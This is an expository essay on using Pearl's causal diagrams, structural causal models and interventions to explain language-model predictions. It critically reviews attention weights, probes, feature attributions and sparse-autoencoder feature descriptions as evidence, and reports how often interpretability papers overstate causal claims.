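# Using causal diagrams and correlational evidence to explain the predictions of large language models

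## What is a causal diagram, and what can it say about a language model?

A causal diagram is a drawing in which nodes stand for variables and an arrow from one variable to another stands for a direct causal influence. The geneticist Sewall Wright used an early form in the 1920s to separate the effects of heredity and environment on the coat patterns of guinea pigs. In the 1990s the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed these diagrams into a mathematical theory of cause and effect, which epidemiologists and social scientists now use when they cannot run an experiment. More recently, researchers have applied the theory to large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots. They want to explain why a model gave a particular output, such as why it classified one job applicant as qualified and another as unqualified, or why it classified a patient's complaint as migraine.

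Much of the evidence used to explain a language model's predictions is correlational. Someone observes the model and records which features of the text, or which numbers inside the network, go together with which answers. With a causal diagram, we can work out what follows from this evidence and when an experiment is necessary.

### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each input token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the ones it receives. Researchers call these intermediate numbers activations. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software then picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to these probabilities,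 adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next token.

"The output" can mean several things, so a causal diagram has to specify one. An investigator studying refusals might add up the probabilities of tokens that express refusal, such as "cannot" and "won't". *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), a study of how changes to activations affect what a model writes, uses this measure. A cause can also have no effect on the next token but affect later text. In classification tasks, the output is usually the set of probabilities for the few permitted answers.

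### Structural causal models

A diagram by itself contains no numbers. Calculation requires a structural causal model (SCM), which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define as four things taken together:

- U, the exogenous or background variables. Factors outside the model fix their values.
- V, the endogenous variables, whose values depend on other variables in the model.
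- F, a set of equations, one for each endogenous variable. Each has the form v = f(pa, u), where pa stands for the values of the variable's direct causes (its "parents" in the diagram) and u for its background terms.
- P(U), a probability distribution over the background variables.

If the diagram has no loops, the background values settle everything else, and all the randomness of the system sits in P(U).

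Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the definition with a drug. Some patients have a natural resistance to a disease (R = 1) and others have none (R = 0). Resistant patients usually develop hypertension (H = 1). Doctors who see hypertension usually prescribe the drug (D = 1), which helps resistant patients and harms the rest. S = 1 means that the patient survives. Three more background terms, A, B and C, produce the exceptions:

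- H = 1 if R = 1 and A = 1. Otherwise H = 0.
- D = 1 if H = 1 and B = 1, or if H = 0 and B = 0. Otherwise D = 0.
- S = 1 if D = 1 and R = 1, or if D = 0, R = 1 and C = 1, or if D = 0, R = 0 and C = 0. Otherwise S = 0.

The background terms are independent and equal 1 with probability 0.25 (R), 0.95 (A), 0.9 (B) and 0.7 (C). So a quarter of the population is resistant, and doctors follow the rule "drug for hypertension, no drug otherwise" 90% of the time. Resistant patients all survive if they take the drug, and 70% survive if they don't. Patients without resistance all die if they take the drug, and 30% survive if they don't.

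The diagram for this system has the arrows R → H → D → S and R → S. The path H → D → S is a chain, and D is a mediator, a variable through which hypertension affects survival. If the chain were the only link between hypertension and survival, the two would not correlate among patients with the same treatment. But there is also a fork, H ← R → S, because resistance is a common cause of hypertension and survival. Resistance also affects treatment through hypertension, so it is a confounder of the drug and survival, and the two would correlate even if the drug had no effect on survival.

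The remaining shape is the collider, A → B ← C, where two arrows meet at B. Here A and C are unrelated overall but can become correlated when we look only at cases with a particular value of B. Suppose food quality and service quality are unrelated across restaurant reviews, and a reviewer writes "disappointing" if either is bad. Someone who collects only reviews containing that word will find that good food goes with bad service, since something must have disappointed the reviewer. The correlation comes from how the investigator chose the sample. This mistake is easy to make with texts, because a text is a common effect of everything its author wanted to convey.

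D-separation is Pearl's rule for reading correlations off a diagram built from these three shapes. Holding the middle variable of a chain or fork fixed blocks the path through it. A collider blocks its path unless it or one of its effects is held fixed. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, restate the rule's guarantee that if the fixed variables block every path between X and Y, then X and Y are independent, given those variables, in every distribution that fits the diagram. Data in which X and Y are dependent given those variables are therefore evidence against the diagram. If some path stays open, X and Y are dependent, given the fixed variables, in at least one distribution that fits the diagram.

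The assumptions in a diagram therefore lie in the arrows its author leaves out, as Park and Lee insist, because a missing arrow rules out a direct influence while an arrow only allows for one. For example, the drug diagram has no arrow from hypertension to survival, so it assumes that high blood pressure affects survival only by prompting a prescription, which a doctor would dispute before disputing any of the arrows.

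A causal diagram doesn't show how large an effect is. *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), a statistician's review of Pearl's popular book on causation, accepts this as a sensible division of labour, in which the diagram shows whether an effect exists and statistical modelling estimates its size. The size matters a good deal for language models. It is unsurprising that an applicant's name has some influence on a model's verdict, given how many of the model's calculations involve the name. The applicant would want to know whether it changes the probability of "qualified" by a tenth of a percentage point or by thirty percentage points.

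### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions about a system into three levels, which *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note on his university website, labels association, intervention and counterfactuals. A shop's records can show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss (association), but not what would happen if the shop doubled the price (intervention), because customers would then behave differently from those in the records. Questions about whether something would have happened to the same person had things gone otherwise (counterfactuals) are harder still. The drug example gives a different number at each level.

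At the level of association, we compare the patients who took the drug with those who did not. Of those who took it, 74% survived, so P(S = 1 | D = 1) = 0.74. Of those who did not, 32% survived, so P(S = 1 | D = 0) = 0.32. Anyone with only these records would recommend the drug.

An intervention sets a variable from outside. Pearl writes do(D = 1) for giving everyone the drug. In the SCM, this means replacing the equation for D with D = 1 and leaving the other equations and the background distribution unchanged. In the diagram, it removes the arrow into D. Only resistant patients then survive, so P(S = 1 | do(D = 1)) = 0.25. If no one gets the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive, so P(S = 1 | do(D = 0)) = 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.40. The drug therefore lowers survival by 15 percentage points. Treated patients survived more often in the records because 74% of them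 were resistant, compared with 5% of untreated patients.

Reversals of this kind do not require finely tuned numbers. Park and Lee describe a clinic where doctors give one of two treatments only to the oldest patients, who never recover on either. That treatment looks useless in the records, but it is the better one for the population as a whole. The reversal holds for every value of the parameter that measures how much worse the alternative is.

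Seeing and doing also differ when one variable can reveal another's value but has no causal effect on it. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of rolling two dice and recording only their sum and difference. Someone who learns that the sum is 2 knows that the difference is 0, because both dice must show a one. If someone instead announces a sum of 2 regardless of what the dice show, the probability that the difference is 0 remains one in six.

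The review of Pearl's book questions whether the do-operator makes sense as a general tool, and Bareinboim and colleagues mention published scepticism about both the interventional and the counterfactual level. The doubt is stronger for some variables than for others. We can imagine a doctor who prescribes to everybody, but it is less clear what it would mean to set an applicant's ethnicity from outside. It could mean changing the name at the top of the CV or changing the life that the CV describes. This difficulty disappears inside a neural network, because an engineer can overwrite an activation with any number and let the program continue.

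Counterfactual questions are about cases that have already happened, such as whether a drug would have saved a patient who did not get it and died. Pearl's method for answering them has three steps, called abduction, action and prediction.

1. Infer the background terms from what happened. Two kinds of patient go untreated and die: resistant ones who were unlucky, with probability 0.0105, and patients without resistance, with probability 0.4725. The chance that this patient was resistant is therefore 0.0105 / 0.483, or about 2%.
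2. Change the variable. Replace the equation for D with D = 1.
3. Recompute the outcome with the inferred background terms. A treated patient survives only if resistant, so the answer is about 2%.

The interventional figure for a patient picked at random was 25%. For this patient it is 2%, because the death is evidence about what kind of patient this was. The same steps show that only about 11% of the patients who went untreated and lived would have survived with the drug. The doctors were choosing well, since 44% of the population survives under their practice, more than if they had treated everyone or no one, although the drug is harmful on average.

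The third level is demanding because it concerns "the same case". *What is a counterfactual*, an elementary introduction, illustrates this with a dice game. To say how the game would have gone after a different move, we have to know whether the next roll would have been the same roll or a fresh one, and we may not be able to determine that from the rules as a player sees them.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for almost all SCMs, complete data from one level leave some questions at the higher levels without a unique answer. An assumption about the mechanism, such as a causal diagram, or data from a higher level can help answer them.

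Anyone can give the same language model two texts that differ in a single phrase, whereas nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment at the same time. If the software always picks the most likely token, nothing but the phrase varies between the runs, while random sampling adds noise. A log of the model's past answers, however long, provides only evidence of association. Testing whether the phrase changes the answer requires an experiment, which costs a few cents.

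### Four diagrams behind one prediction

Suppose a company uses a language model to read CVs, and the model marks an applicant as unqualified. Someone who asks why could be asking about any of four causal systems, which are easy to confuse because the word "model" and the applicant's CV appear in all of them. The table names each one. "Weights" are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed when the model is in use.

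| Diagram | Arrows run from | "Why" question | Where the arrows come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| World diagram | concepts in the world → text → prediction | Which facts about the applicant made a difference to the verdict? | An expert usually assumes them; researchers know them only when they have built the data themselves |
| Network diagram | tokens → activations → probabilities | By what computation did this text lead to this verdict? | Anyone with the weights knows them all; a simplified version is an inference |
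| Perceived-concept diagram | text → concepts as the model labels them → prediction | What did the model find in the text, and which findings led to the verdict? | Researchers infer them from the model's answers, within a structure that they assume |
| Training diagram | training data → weights → output | Why does the model respond to such CVs in this way at all? | The overall direction is known; links from particular data to particular behaviour are inferences |

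The most complete world diagrams to date are artificial. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) provides full SCMs for three tasks: detecting a disease from a patient's description, screening CVs, and predicting workplace violence. Each concept has an equation and a random noise term. A language model then writes a text from the concept values, a template taken from real texts, and a description of an invented author. Like the noise terms, the template and the author count as background terms. The model under study then makes its prediction from the text.

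To produce a counterfactual, Toker and colleagues set one concept to a new value, recompute every concept downstream of it, keep all the background terms the same, and have the writing model generate the text again. They can skip the first step of the three-step procedure because they drew the background terms themselves. This method changes more than swapping a word would. If the diagram has an arrow from education to work experience, changing the education also changes the work experience, and the new CV reflects both.

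With real CVs, nobody knows the equations or the noise terms, and the diagram is an expert's opinion about how applicants' lives affect what they write. Toker and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the process themselves and using synthetic texts. Their counterfactuals are exact for that process, but they call them "silver" because the process and the texts are synthetic.

The network diagram is the opposite case. *Position* (Karimi, 2026), which argues that explainable AI is causal inference under another name, treats a neural network itself as an SCM. The endogenous variables are the layers and outputs, and the background terms are the particular input and any outside randomness. The background terms are then trivial to infer, since the input is recorded. Bareinboim and colleagues note that researchers who know the mechanisms themselves can answer any causal question by direct computation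 or simulation. Their examples are molecular biology and Newtonian mechanics, but a language model fits the description better than either.

Developers of proprietary models keep the weights private, so outsiders can only vary the text and observe the answers. Even researchers who have the weights seldom work with the whole computation. They draw a reduced diagram of the few components they believe produce a behaviour, such as some of the attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. This diagram is a hypothesis. One way to test it is to check whether interventions on the diagram have the same effects as corresponding interventions on the network. Researchers call this relation causal abstraction.

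In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) introduced the perceived-concept diagram, which they say nobody had worked on before. Their example is a model that sorts patients' descriptions into migraine, sinusitis and influenza. The value of a concept such as "headache" is the set of diagnoses that the model treats it as supporting, which might be migraine and sinusitis but not influenza. An empty set means that the concept is missing or irrelevant. With three diagnoses, each concept has eight possible values. The diagram starts with the text and ends with the prediction, and the researchers infer the arrows in between from data.

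Two features of this construction limit what it can establish. First, Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues assume that the text affects the prediction only through the concepts on their list. If the model also responds to an unlisted feature, such as the length of the complaint, the diagram omits it, and its effect may be wrongly attributed to a listed concept. Second, the term "perceived" overstates what the concept values represent. They come from prompting the model to label the text in a separate run, so they are the model's later answers about the text, not a measurement of the computation that produced the diagnosis. The paper lists this dependence on the model's own labels among its limitations.

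Even so, the study yields the clearest evidence that the diagrams are distinct. Its medical texts come from the dataset of Toker and colleagues, so the world diagram behind them is known. When asked for the concepts that distinguish the diagnoses, three language models gave much the same list, which matched the symptoms used to generate the texts. But the method found different arrows between those concepts for each model. If the inferred arrows are correct, the true medical diagram would misdescribe how at least two of the three models reached their diagnoses.

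Nobody disputes the basic links in the training diagram, that training data shape the weights and the weights shape the output. More specific claims are harder to establish. Toker and colleagues found that GPT-4o and some other proprietary models barely changed their predictions when the researchers changed demographic concepts, while models further trained on the task's own data tracked the effects that the SCM had built into those data. They suggest that post-training, the later stage in which developers adjust a model's behaviour, probably explains the low sensitivity. This is a reasonable guess, but the models also differ in many other ways. Testing it would require two copies of a model, one with the relevant post-training and one without, which only the developers can make.

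Pietsch (2026) argues in *Words as Difference Makers* that neither Pearl's interventions nor the rival theory of potential outcomes explains much about how language models learn causal structure from text. In his view, the learning resembles an older method of experiment. Training exposes the model to word sequences in an enormous range of contexts, and the variation reveals which words make a difference to what follows and which don't. If he is right, Pearl's framework describes the learning process poorly, but we can still draw a diagram of training and intervene on it. Removing a set of documents and training again is a very clear case of what Pearl calls "doing", though it is very expensive.

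Karimi sorts "why" questions similarly. "Why are most successful applicants male?" is about the world, a question about the architecture or the weights is about the model, and "How can I change my loan rejection?" is about a decision. Answering the last question takes two diagrams, one to show which changes to the application would alter the decision, and another to show which changes the applicant can make and what else would change along with them. For example, the model may well respond to the applicant's age, but the applicant can't change it.

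### Why a fully known network still needs an explanation

Anyone with a language model's weights can explain any output completely. A model with eight billion weights performs very roughly sixteen billion additions and multiplications per token, and a printout of these would be a correct causal explanation of the token that requires no assumptions. But the printout would be useless for the reason Karimi gives about networks in general, which is that people can't comprehend billions of nodes even though the computation graph is exactly known.

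The printout would be hard to understand even if it were short. If a method cut it to ten lines, and one line stated that activation 2,071 in layer 14 had risen from 0.3 to 1.9, the reader would still not know what that meant. An activation is not about anything until someone has connected it with a concept, such as the applicant's lack of a degree, and shown that the connection holds up. The network's equations do not name these concepts, so the explainer has to introduce new variables with names that people understand and then establish how those variables are causally related.

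This limits the central claim of Karimi's paper. His first theorem is that anyone who has the true SCM of a system can answer every standard question of explainable AI, and his second is that anyone who has a wrong SCM will get at least one of those questions wrong. The second theorem assumes that the questions are rich enough to tell any two SCMs apart, which is most of its conclusion. The first is sound as far as it goes, but engineers already have the exact SCM of a language model's computation, and people still want explanations. Karimi presents the true SCM as an ideal to approximate, and he grants that even a perfect SCM of pixels would be unhelpful until someone translated it into concepts.

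How to choose those concepts is an open problem. Karimi accepts that there is probably no single correct way to divide a system into variables, and a good choice for an engineer hunting a bug may be a bad one for a rejected applicant. A poor choice can undermine any analysis that depends on it. If "tone" in a CV combines politeness and length, then "set the tone to formal" describes several different interventions, which may have opposite effects on the model.

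Karimi also reports an objection to the whole approach, which is that people reason by asking what would have happened if an object had not been there, or if a reasonable person had acted instead, rather than with lists of variables. For example, an employment tribunal might ask whether a reasonable recruiter would have rejected the same CV. That question is not about the value of any node in the four diagrams, and an SCM can address it only after someone has decided what a reasonable recruiter considers.

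### Faithful and plausible explanations

Once the explainer can choose the variables, the explanation can be convincing but false, which the printout could not be. An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the output, and plausible if it convinces its readers. Suppose a model rejects a job applicant and the explanation is "too little management experience". This is plausible, because the CV does show little management experience and recruiters care about it. But it is unfaithful if the model still rejects the CV after ten years of management experience are added, and grants an interview when only the name on the original CV is changed. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Few people would believe that a model rejected a CV for using semicolons where most use bullet points, though that could be true.

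We can establish whether an explanation is plausible by asking readers. Their approval is poor evidence that the explanation is faithful, because they judge it by how they would have decided themselves. Language models make this problem worse because they can write fluent reasons for almost any verdict, and Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues note that these explanations are often unfaithful.

Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires comparing it with causal effects. Toker and colleagues build on a minimal condition from earlier work: an explanation should rank one concept above another exactly when the first has the larger causal effect on the model's output. This condition concerns only the order of the effects, not their sizes. Checking it still requires knowing the true effects, which is why Toker and colleagues constructed their data from an SCM.

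An explanation can pass this test without describing the model's computation. For example, "Lack of a degree lowered the probability of 'qualified' by twenty points" may exactly describe how changing the applicant's education affects the output, but it doesn't identify which activations mediated the effect. Whether the explanation is faithful depends on the question it was meant to answer.

The standard for an explanation also depends on the scope of the question. Toker and colleagues judge explanations of a model's general behaviour against average effects, and explanations of a single prediction against the effect in that one case. The two effects can differ greatly. The drug lowers survival by 15 points across the population, but every resistant patient who takes it lives. Similarly, an accurate statement about what a model does with CVs on average may be false for the one applicant who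 asked.

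## What does correlational evidence show about how a model works?

Checking an explanation against causal effects takes experiments, so researchers often rely on evidence that is easier to collect, such as attention weights, the accuracy of probes, scores for the importance of each word, or automatic descriptions of features inside the network. All of these measure something real. Mistakes usually arise when people use them to make causal claims, such as "the model based its verdict on this word" or "the model represents honesty in this layer".

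### Attention weights

Language models use a mechanism called attention to combine information from different positions in a text. At each position t, the network holds a list of numbers, h_t. Attention gives each position a weight α_t, with the weights adding up to one, and passes on the weighted sum Σ α_t h_t. The weight records exactly how much of h_t went into the sum. The weights are also easy to display by shading each word, and in the late 2010s many researchers presented such heatmaps as explanations.

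Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice on film reviews, hospital notes, news articles and several other kinds of text. Most of their networks were recurrent, meaning they read a text word by word. These networks read in both directions and had one attention step at the end. Today's language models are transformers, which use attention in every layer, so the paper's measurements don't describe them, but its questions still apply.

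"Attention is not Explanation" first compares attention with two other measures of a word's importance. One is how much the output changes when the word is deleted. The other is the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as the numbers representing the word change. The paper measures agreement in each text with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that equals 1 when two orderings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 on newsgroup posts to 0.47 on notes about diabetes. In a simpler network that does not mix the words before the attention step, the average ranged from 0.48 to 0.84.

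This contrast suggests why the heatmaps mislead. In a recurrent network, the numbers at the position of "waste" also contain information from the rest of the sentence, so a high weight on that position is not a high weight on that word. Transformers have the same problem in every layer after the first.

Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights without changing the rest of the network. They shuffled the weights for each text a hundred times. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the classifier's output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights were high for "waste" and the alternative weights were high for "was", but the prediction was the same. They found such alternatives for many texts. Positive diagnoses of diabetes were an exception. Moving attention away from a few words in the notes changed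 the output, probably because those words determine the diagnosis.

This experiment is an intervention, do(α = α′), although people often cite it as evidence about correlation. It shows that the attention weights had little effect on the prediction for many texts.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the weak correlations but disputed the intervention. They argued that attention could provide one explanation among several. They also objected that a trained network computes its attention weights from the text, whereas Jain and Wallace had picked new weights for each text separately, without showing that any network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained a complete second network to copy the first one's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible. On film reviews, the copy classified as well as the original, with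 F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.906 and 0.902 respectively. Its attention weights differed from the original's by an average of 0.405, on a scale from 0 to about 0.69.

They also found evidence in favour of attention. They took attention weights from trained networks and imposed them on a much simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network reached an F1 of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from a network trained to produce different ones. This suggests that the original weights carry information about which words matter for the task. On two sets of news texts, however, forcing all the weights to be equal lowered F1 by less than 0.01, so attention was barely needed.

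Both papers can be right, because they answer different questions. Jain and Wallace set the attention weights from outside, which cuts the arrow from the text to the weights, as any intervention does, so they did measure whether the weights affect the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter asked whether another network could have made the same predictions with different weights. They found that it could, and said this should give pause to anyone looking for the one faithful interpretation. Highly weighted words still tend to be useful for predicting the label, but this partly reflects which words go with which labels in film reviews.

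The argument went on for years, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) describes later contributions that made the answer depend on the task. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined why a language model uses a word after an instruction not to use it, and measured attention at the moment when the model chose the word or avoided it. In the cases with the strongest pull towards the forbidden word, the average attention on that word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. Attention on "Do not" was 0.006 in both. Nobody could have told success from failure by these averages, but averages over many attention heads can hide a difference in a few of them, so attention may still have played a part. The study calls attention weights a "routing" signal, meaning that they show where information comes from but not what later layers do with it.

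### Probes

Suppose a probe uses a model's layer 8 activations to predict, with 95% accuracy, whether a CV mentions a degree. This suggests that the activations contain this information in a form the probe can extract. However, the probe may have learned the task largely by itself, and the model may not use the information.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) examined how a probe's own learning contributes to its accuracy. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, to label each word with its part of speech. For comparison, they created a control task that assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech label and used it wherever the word occurred, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn this task only by recognising words and memorising their labels. They defined a probe's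 selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe could memorise almost any labelling, so its accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but clearly worse selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), so it is unclear which layer represents parts of speech better.

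Other researchers objected to the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, while in the control task it always has the same label, so the best solution is pure memorisation and the task hardly resembles language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that scored 74.48% on the control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. This is probably because activations carry the identity of each word, so success on the control task does not come from the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to encode the labels given the activations, which makes tuning the probe less important. Control tasks are still used,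 for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

None of these refinements shows whether the model uses what the probe finds. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by deleting the information. They worked with BERT, a transformer that predicts words from the context on both sides, and proceeded as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict a property, such as part of speech, from the activations.
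2. Remove from the activations the directions that the probe relies on.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no probe does noticeably better than always guessing the commonest label.
4. Let BERT predict words from the edited activations, and compare its accuracy with what it achieves after losing the same number of random directions.

The table gives their results in percent, for words that BERT could see in its input.

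| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest-label guess | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.34 | 31.76 | 94.12 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Part of speech (fine) | 89.50 | 13.22 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Named entities | 93.53 | 86.09 | 94.00 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Grammatical dependencies | 76.00 | 11.44 | 94.12 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
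| Start of phrase | 85.12 | 59.25 | 94.00 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| End of phrase | 83.09 | 58.51 | 94.00 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

Coarse part of speech is the clearest example of information that BERT uses to predict words. Removing it lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by less than five. The clearest example of a probe finding information that BERT didn't seem to need is phrase boundaries, since BERT predicted words slightly better without them. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have finished using this information in an earlier layer.

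The drop in accuracy from 94% to 7% is much weaker evidence that BERT uses dependencies than it seems. The procedure removed 738 directions, and this version of BERT represents each token with only 768 numbers, so very little information of any kind was left. Removing random directions lowered accuracy almost as much. When the researchers hid the target word from BERT, as its training does, accuracy was 4.67% after either kind of removal. By the paper's own rule, that is no evidence that the model uses dependencies. The finding on phrase boundaries is also less firm when the word is hidden. Removing them lowered accuracy from 57.71% to 56.89% for starts and 56.19% for ends. Random removal lowered it a little less, so BERT may make slight use of phrase boundaries.

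Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with importance across the six properties. Six properties are too few to establish much, but the result for phrase boundaries alone shows that high probe accuracy doesn't guarantee that the model uses the property.

Deletion is also limited because it removes whatever correlates with the property. The researchers checked for this by giving the network the correct labels and retraining its last step, which restored most of the performance for every property except dependencies. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) changes the value of a property in the activations instead of erasing it.

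The problem persists with current models. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which a linear probe was accurate, but pushing the activations along the probe's direction did not reliably change what the model did. The paper also notes that many probes can reach the same accuracy using different directions, so a probe's accuracy does not show which direction the model uses, if any.

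### Feature attributions

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to the output. The simplest method deletes a word, runs the model again and records how the output changes. Gradient methods calculate how much the output would change if the numbers that represent the word changed slightly. SHAP, a popular method, averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features.

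Deleting a word and running the model again is an intervention on the model's input, and a gradient is the limiting effect of smaller and smaller interventions. No confounder can produce the result, because the investigator sets the input. Joshi and colleagues classify both methods as associational evidence, which is too crude. Karimi notes that some researchers read attributions as estimates of causal effects for the individual case. This reading is often reasonable as a statement about the model's function.

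The difficulty is that an intervention may not change what we want to study. Deleting "ten" from "ten years' experience" leaves a phrase that no applicant would write, and the effect of this deletion may be quite different from the effect of having less experience, which is what the applicant cares about. The investigator also has to decide whether to delete the word, replace it with a blank, or substitute another word, and Joshi and colleagues point out that this choice can change the scores even when the model stays the same. Gradients avoid deletion but describe adjustments that no text can produce, because a word can't be partly replaced by another.

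Many methods go beyond raw effects and divide the output among the features. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores sum to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, such as the average output. It is linear if each feature's score for the sum of two models equals the sum of its scores for the two models. SHAP has both properties.

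Suppose a model scores applicants only by their years of experience. An applicant with five years gets 0.5, and the average score is 0.3. Completeness then requires the attribution for experience to be 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2. As long as the score at five years and the average stay the same, the attribution is +0.2 whether the score rises or falls between four and six years. If the score falls, an applicant who reads "experience: +0.2" may conclude that another year would help when it would lower their score.

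Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that, if the class of possible models is flexible enough, any attribution value can occur with any response of the output to small changes in the feature. For each such pair, a single model in the class has both under every complete and linear attribution method. So a test that uses only the attribution to decide whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the output can do no better than random guessing.

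The theorem shows that this behavior is possible in a rich class of models, but not how often it occurs in trained language models. It also doesn't apply to raw gradients or simple deletion, because these methods are not complete in general. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) notes that the proof needs complicated functions made of many linear pieces, and presents a different impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It recommends scoring groups of features together. This suits a phrase like "not bad", where it makes little sense to ask how much each word contributes on its own.

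For the applicant, the remedy is to ask the model directly: change five years to six in the CV and run it again.

### Descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features

Attributions concern the input. To describe what happens inside a network, many researchers now use sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a list of activations, a, as a longer list φ(a) in which most entries are zero, and to reconstruct the original activations from it. Training minimises the average of

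‖a − ψ(φ(a))‖² + λ‖φ(a)‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, where the function ψ turns the new list back into activations. The second term penalises large entries, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers call each entry of the new list a feature and hope that features will be easier to understand than single activations.

A language model can have many thousands of features, so researchers use language models to describe them. One model reads passages that strongly activate a feature and proposes a description, such as "mentions of medication". A model then uses the description to predict which new passages will activate the feature, and researchers score the description by how accurate these predictions are. A good score means that the feature's activation correlates with text that fits the description. This evidence is correlational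 because the method doesn't test how changing the feature affects the output, so the feature may have no effect on what the studied model writes.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a good automatic interpretability score shows that a network has learned anything. They applied sparse autoencoders to untrained transformers with random weights, which cannot do anything useful with language. The scores did not distinguish these networks from trained ones.

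This is probably because a random network still computes its activations from the text. If a feature responds whenever the word "doctor" occurs, the description "the word doctor" will predict it very well. That description is accurate, but it describes a property of the text that the random calculation preserved. Features in a trained network may still be meaningful, but a high score cannot establish this when features in an untrained network also score highly. Researchers can make the score more informative by also reporting it for a random network of the same design, much as Hewitt and Liang compared a probe's accuracy with its accuracy on a control task.

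How someone describes a feature also depends on which passages they have seen. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a feature labeled "honesty" because it is more active in honest texts than in dishonest ones. If the honest texts were also more formal, "formality" would fit equally well. Distinguishing the two requires texts that are honest and casual, or dishonest and formal. Training also doesn't determine a unique set of features, because several different sparse lists can reconstruct the activations about equally well.

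### Why more observations do not close the gap

Strong correlations, even in large amounts of data, are not generally enough to establish what causes what. The causal hierarchy theorem, a result by Bareinboim and colleagues about Pearl's three levels, shows that for almost every SCM, even complete knowledge of the associations leaves some question about interventions open. "Almost every" means that an SCM drawn at random has zero probability of being an exception.

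Two networks can have the same correlation between an activation and a behavior but produce that behavior differently. Suppose half of the requests sent to each of two networks mention a weapon. In both networks, activation H is high exactly when the request mentions a weapon, and both refuse exactly those requests. Network A's later layers compute the refusal from H. Network B's later layers do not use H and instead compute the refusal from other activations that carry the same information. A probe on H predicts refusals with 100% accuracy in either network. If an engineer holds H low, network A stops refusing requests, while network B still refuses half of them.

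Logging more requests wouldn't distinguish the two networks, because they behave identically on every one. The log is compatible with H causing all the refusals or none of them. In network B, the weapon in the request is a confounder of H and the refusal. Joshi and colleagues describe the same possibility in real models, where an earlier layer may encode a concept that affects both the activations under study and the refusal.

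The theorem applies only to conclusions drawn from observations. An engineer with access to the weights can also trace the connections from H to the output or change H, and has to do one of these before writing that H causes refusals.

### How often do published claims go beyond the evidence?

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models, published between 2021 and 2026. For each claim, they recorded the level of Pearl's hierarchy that the method supports and the level that the wording suggests. For methods, they counted probing as association and changing an activation as intervention. For wording, they counted "predicts" as association, "causally affects" as intervention, and "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit" as the highest level.

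Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 (53.5%, 95% confidence interval 44% to 63%) used wording that went beyond the method. In 76 claims the wording went one level too far, typically when a paper experimented on activations and then wrote about "the circuit". In 23 it went two levels too far, typically when a paper used a probe and then wrote "encodes". Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the papers. On average, papers that searched for circuits went beyond their method in 64% of their claims, and applied papers did so in 35%.

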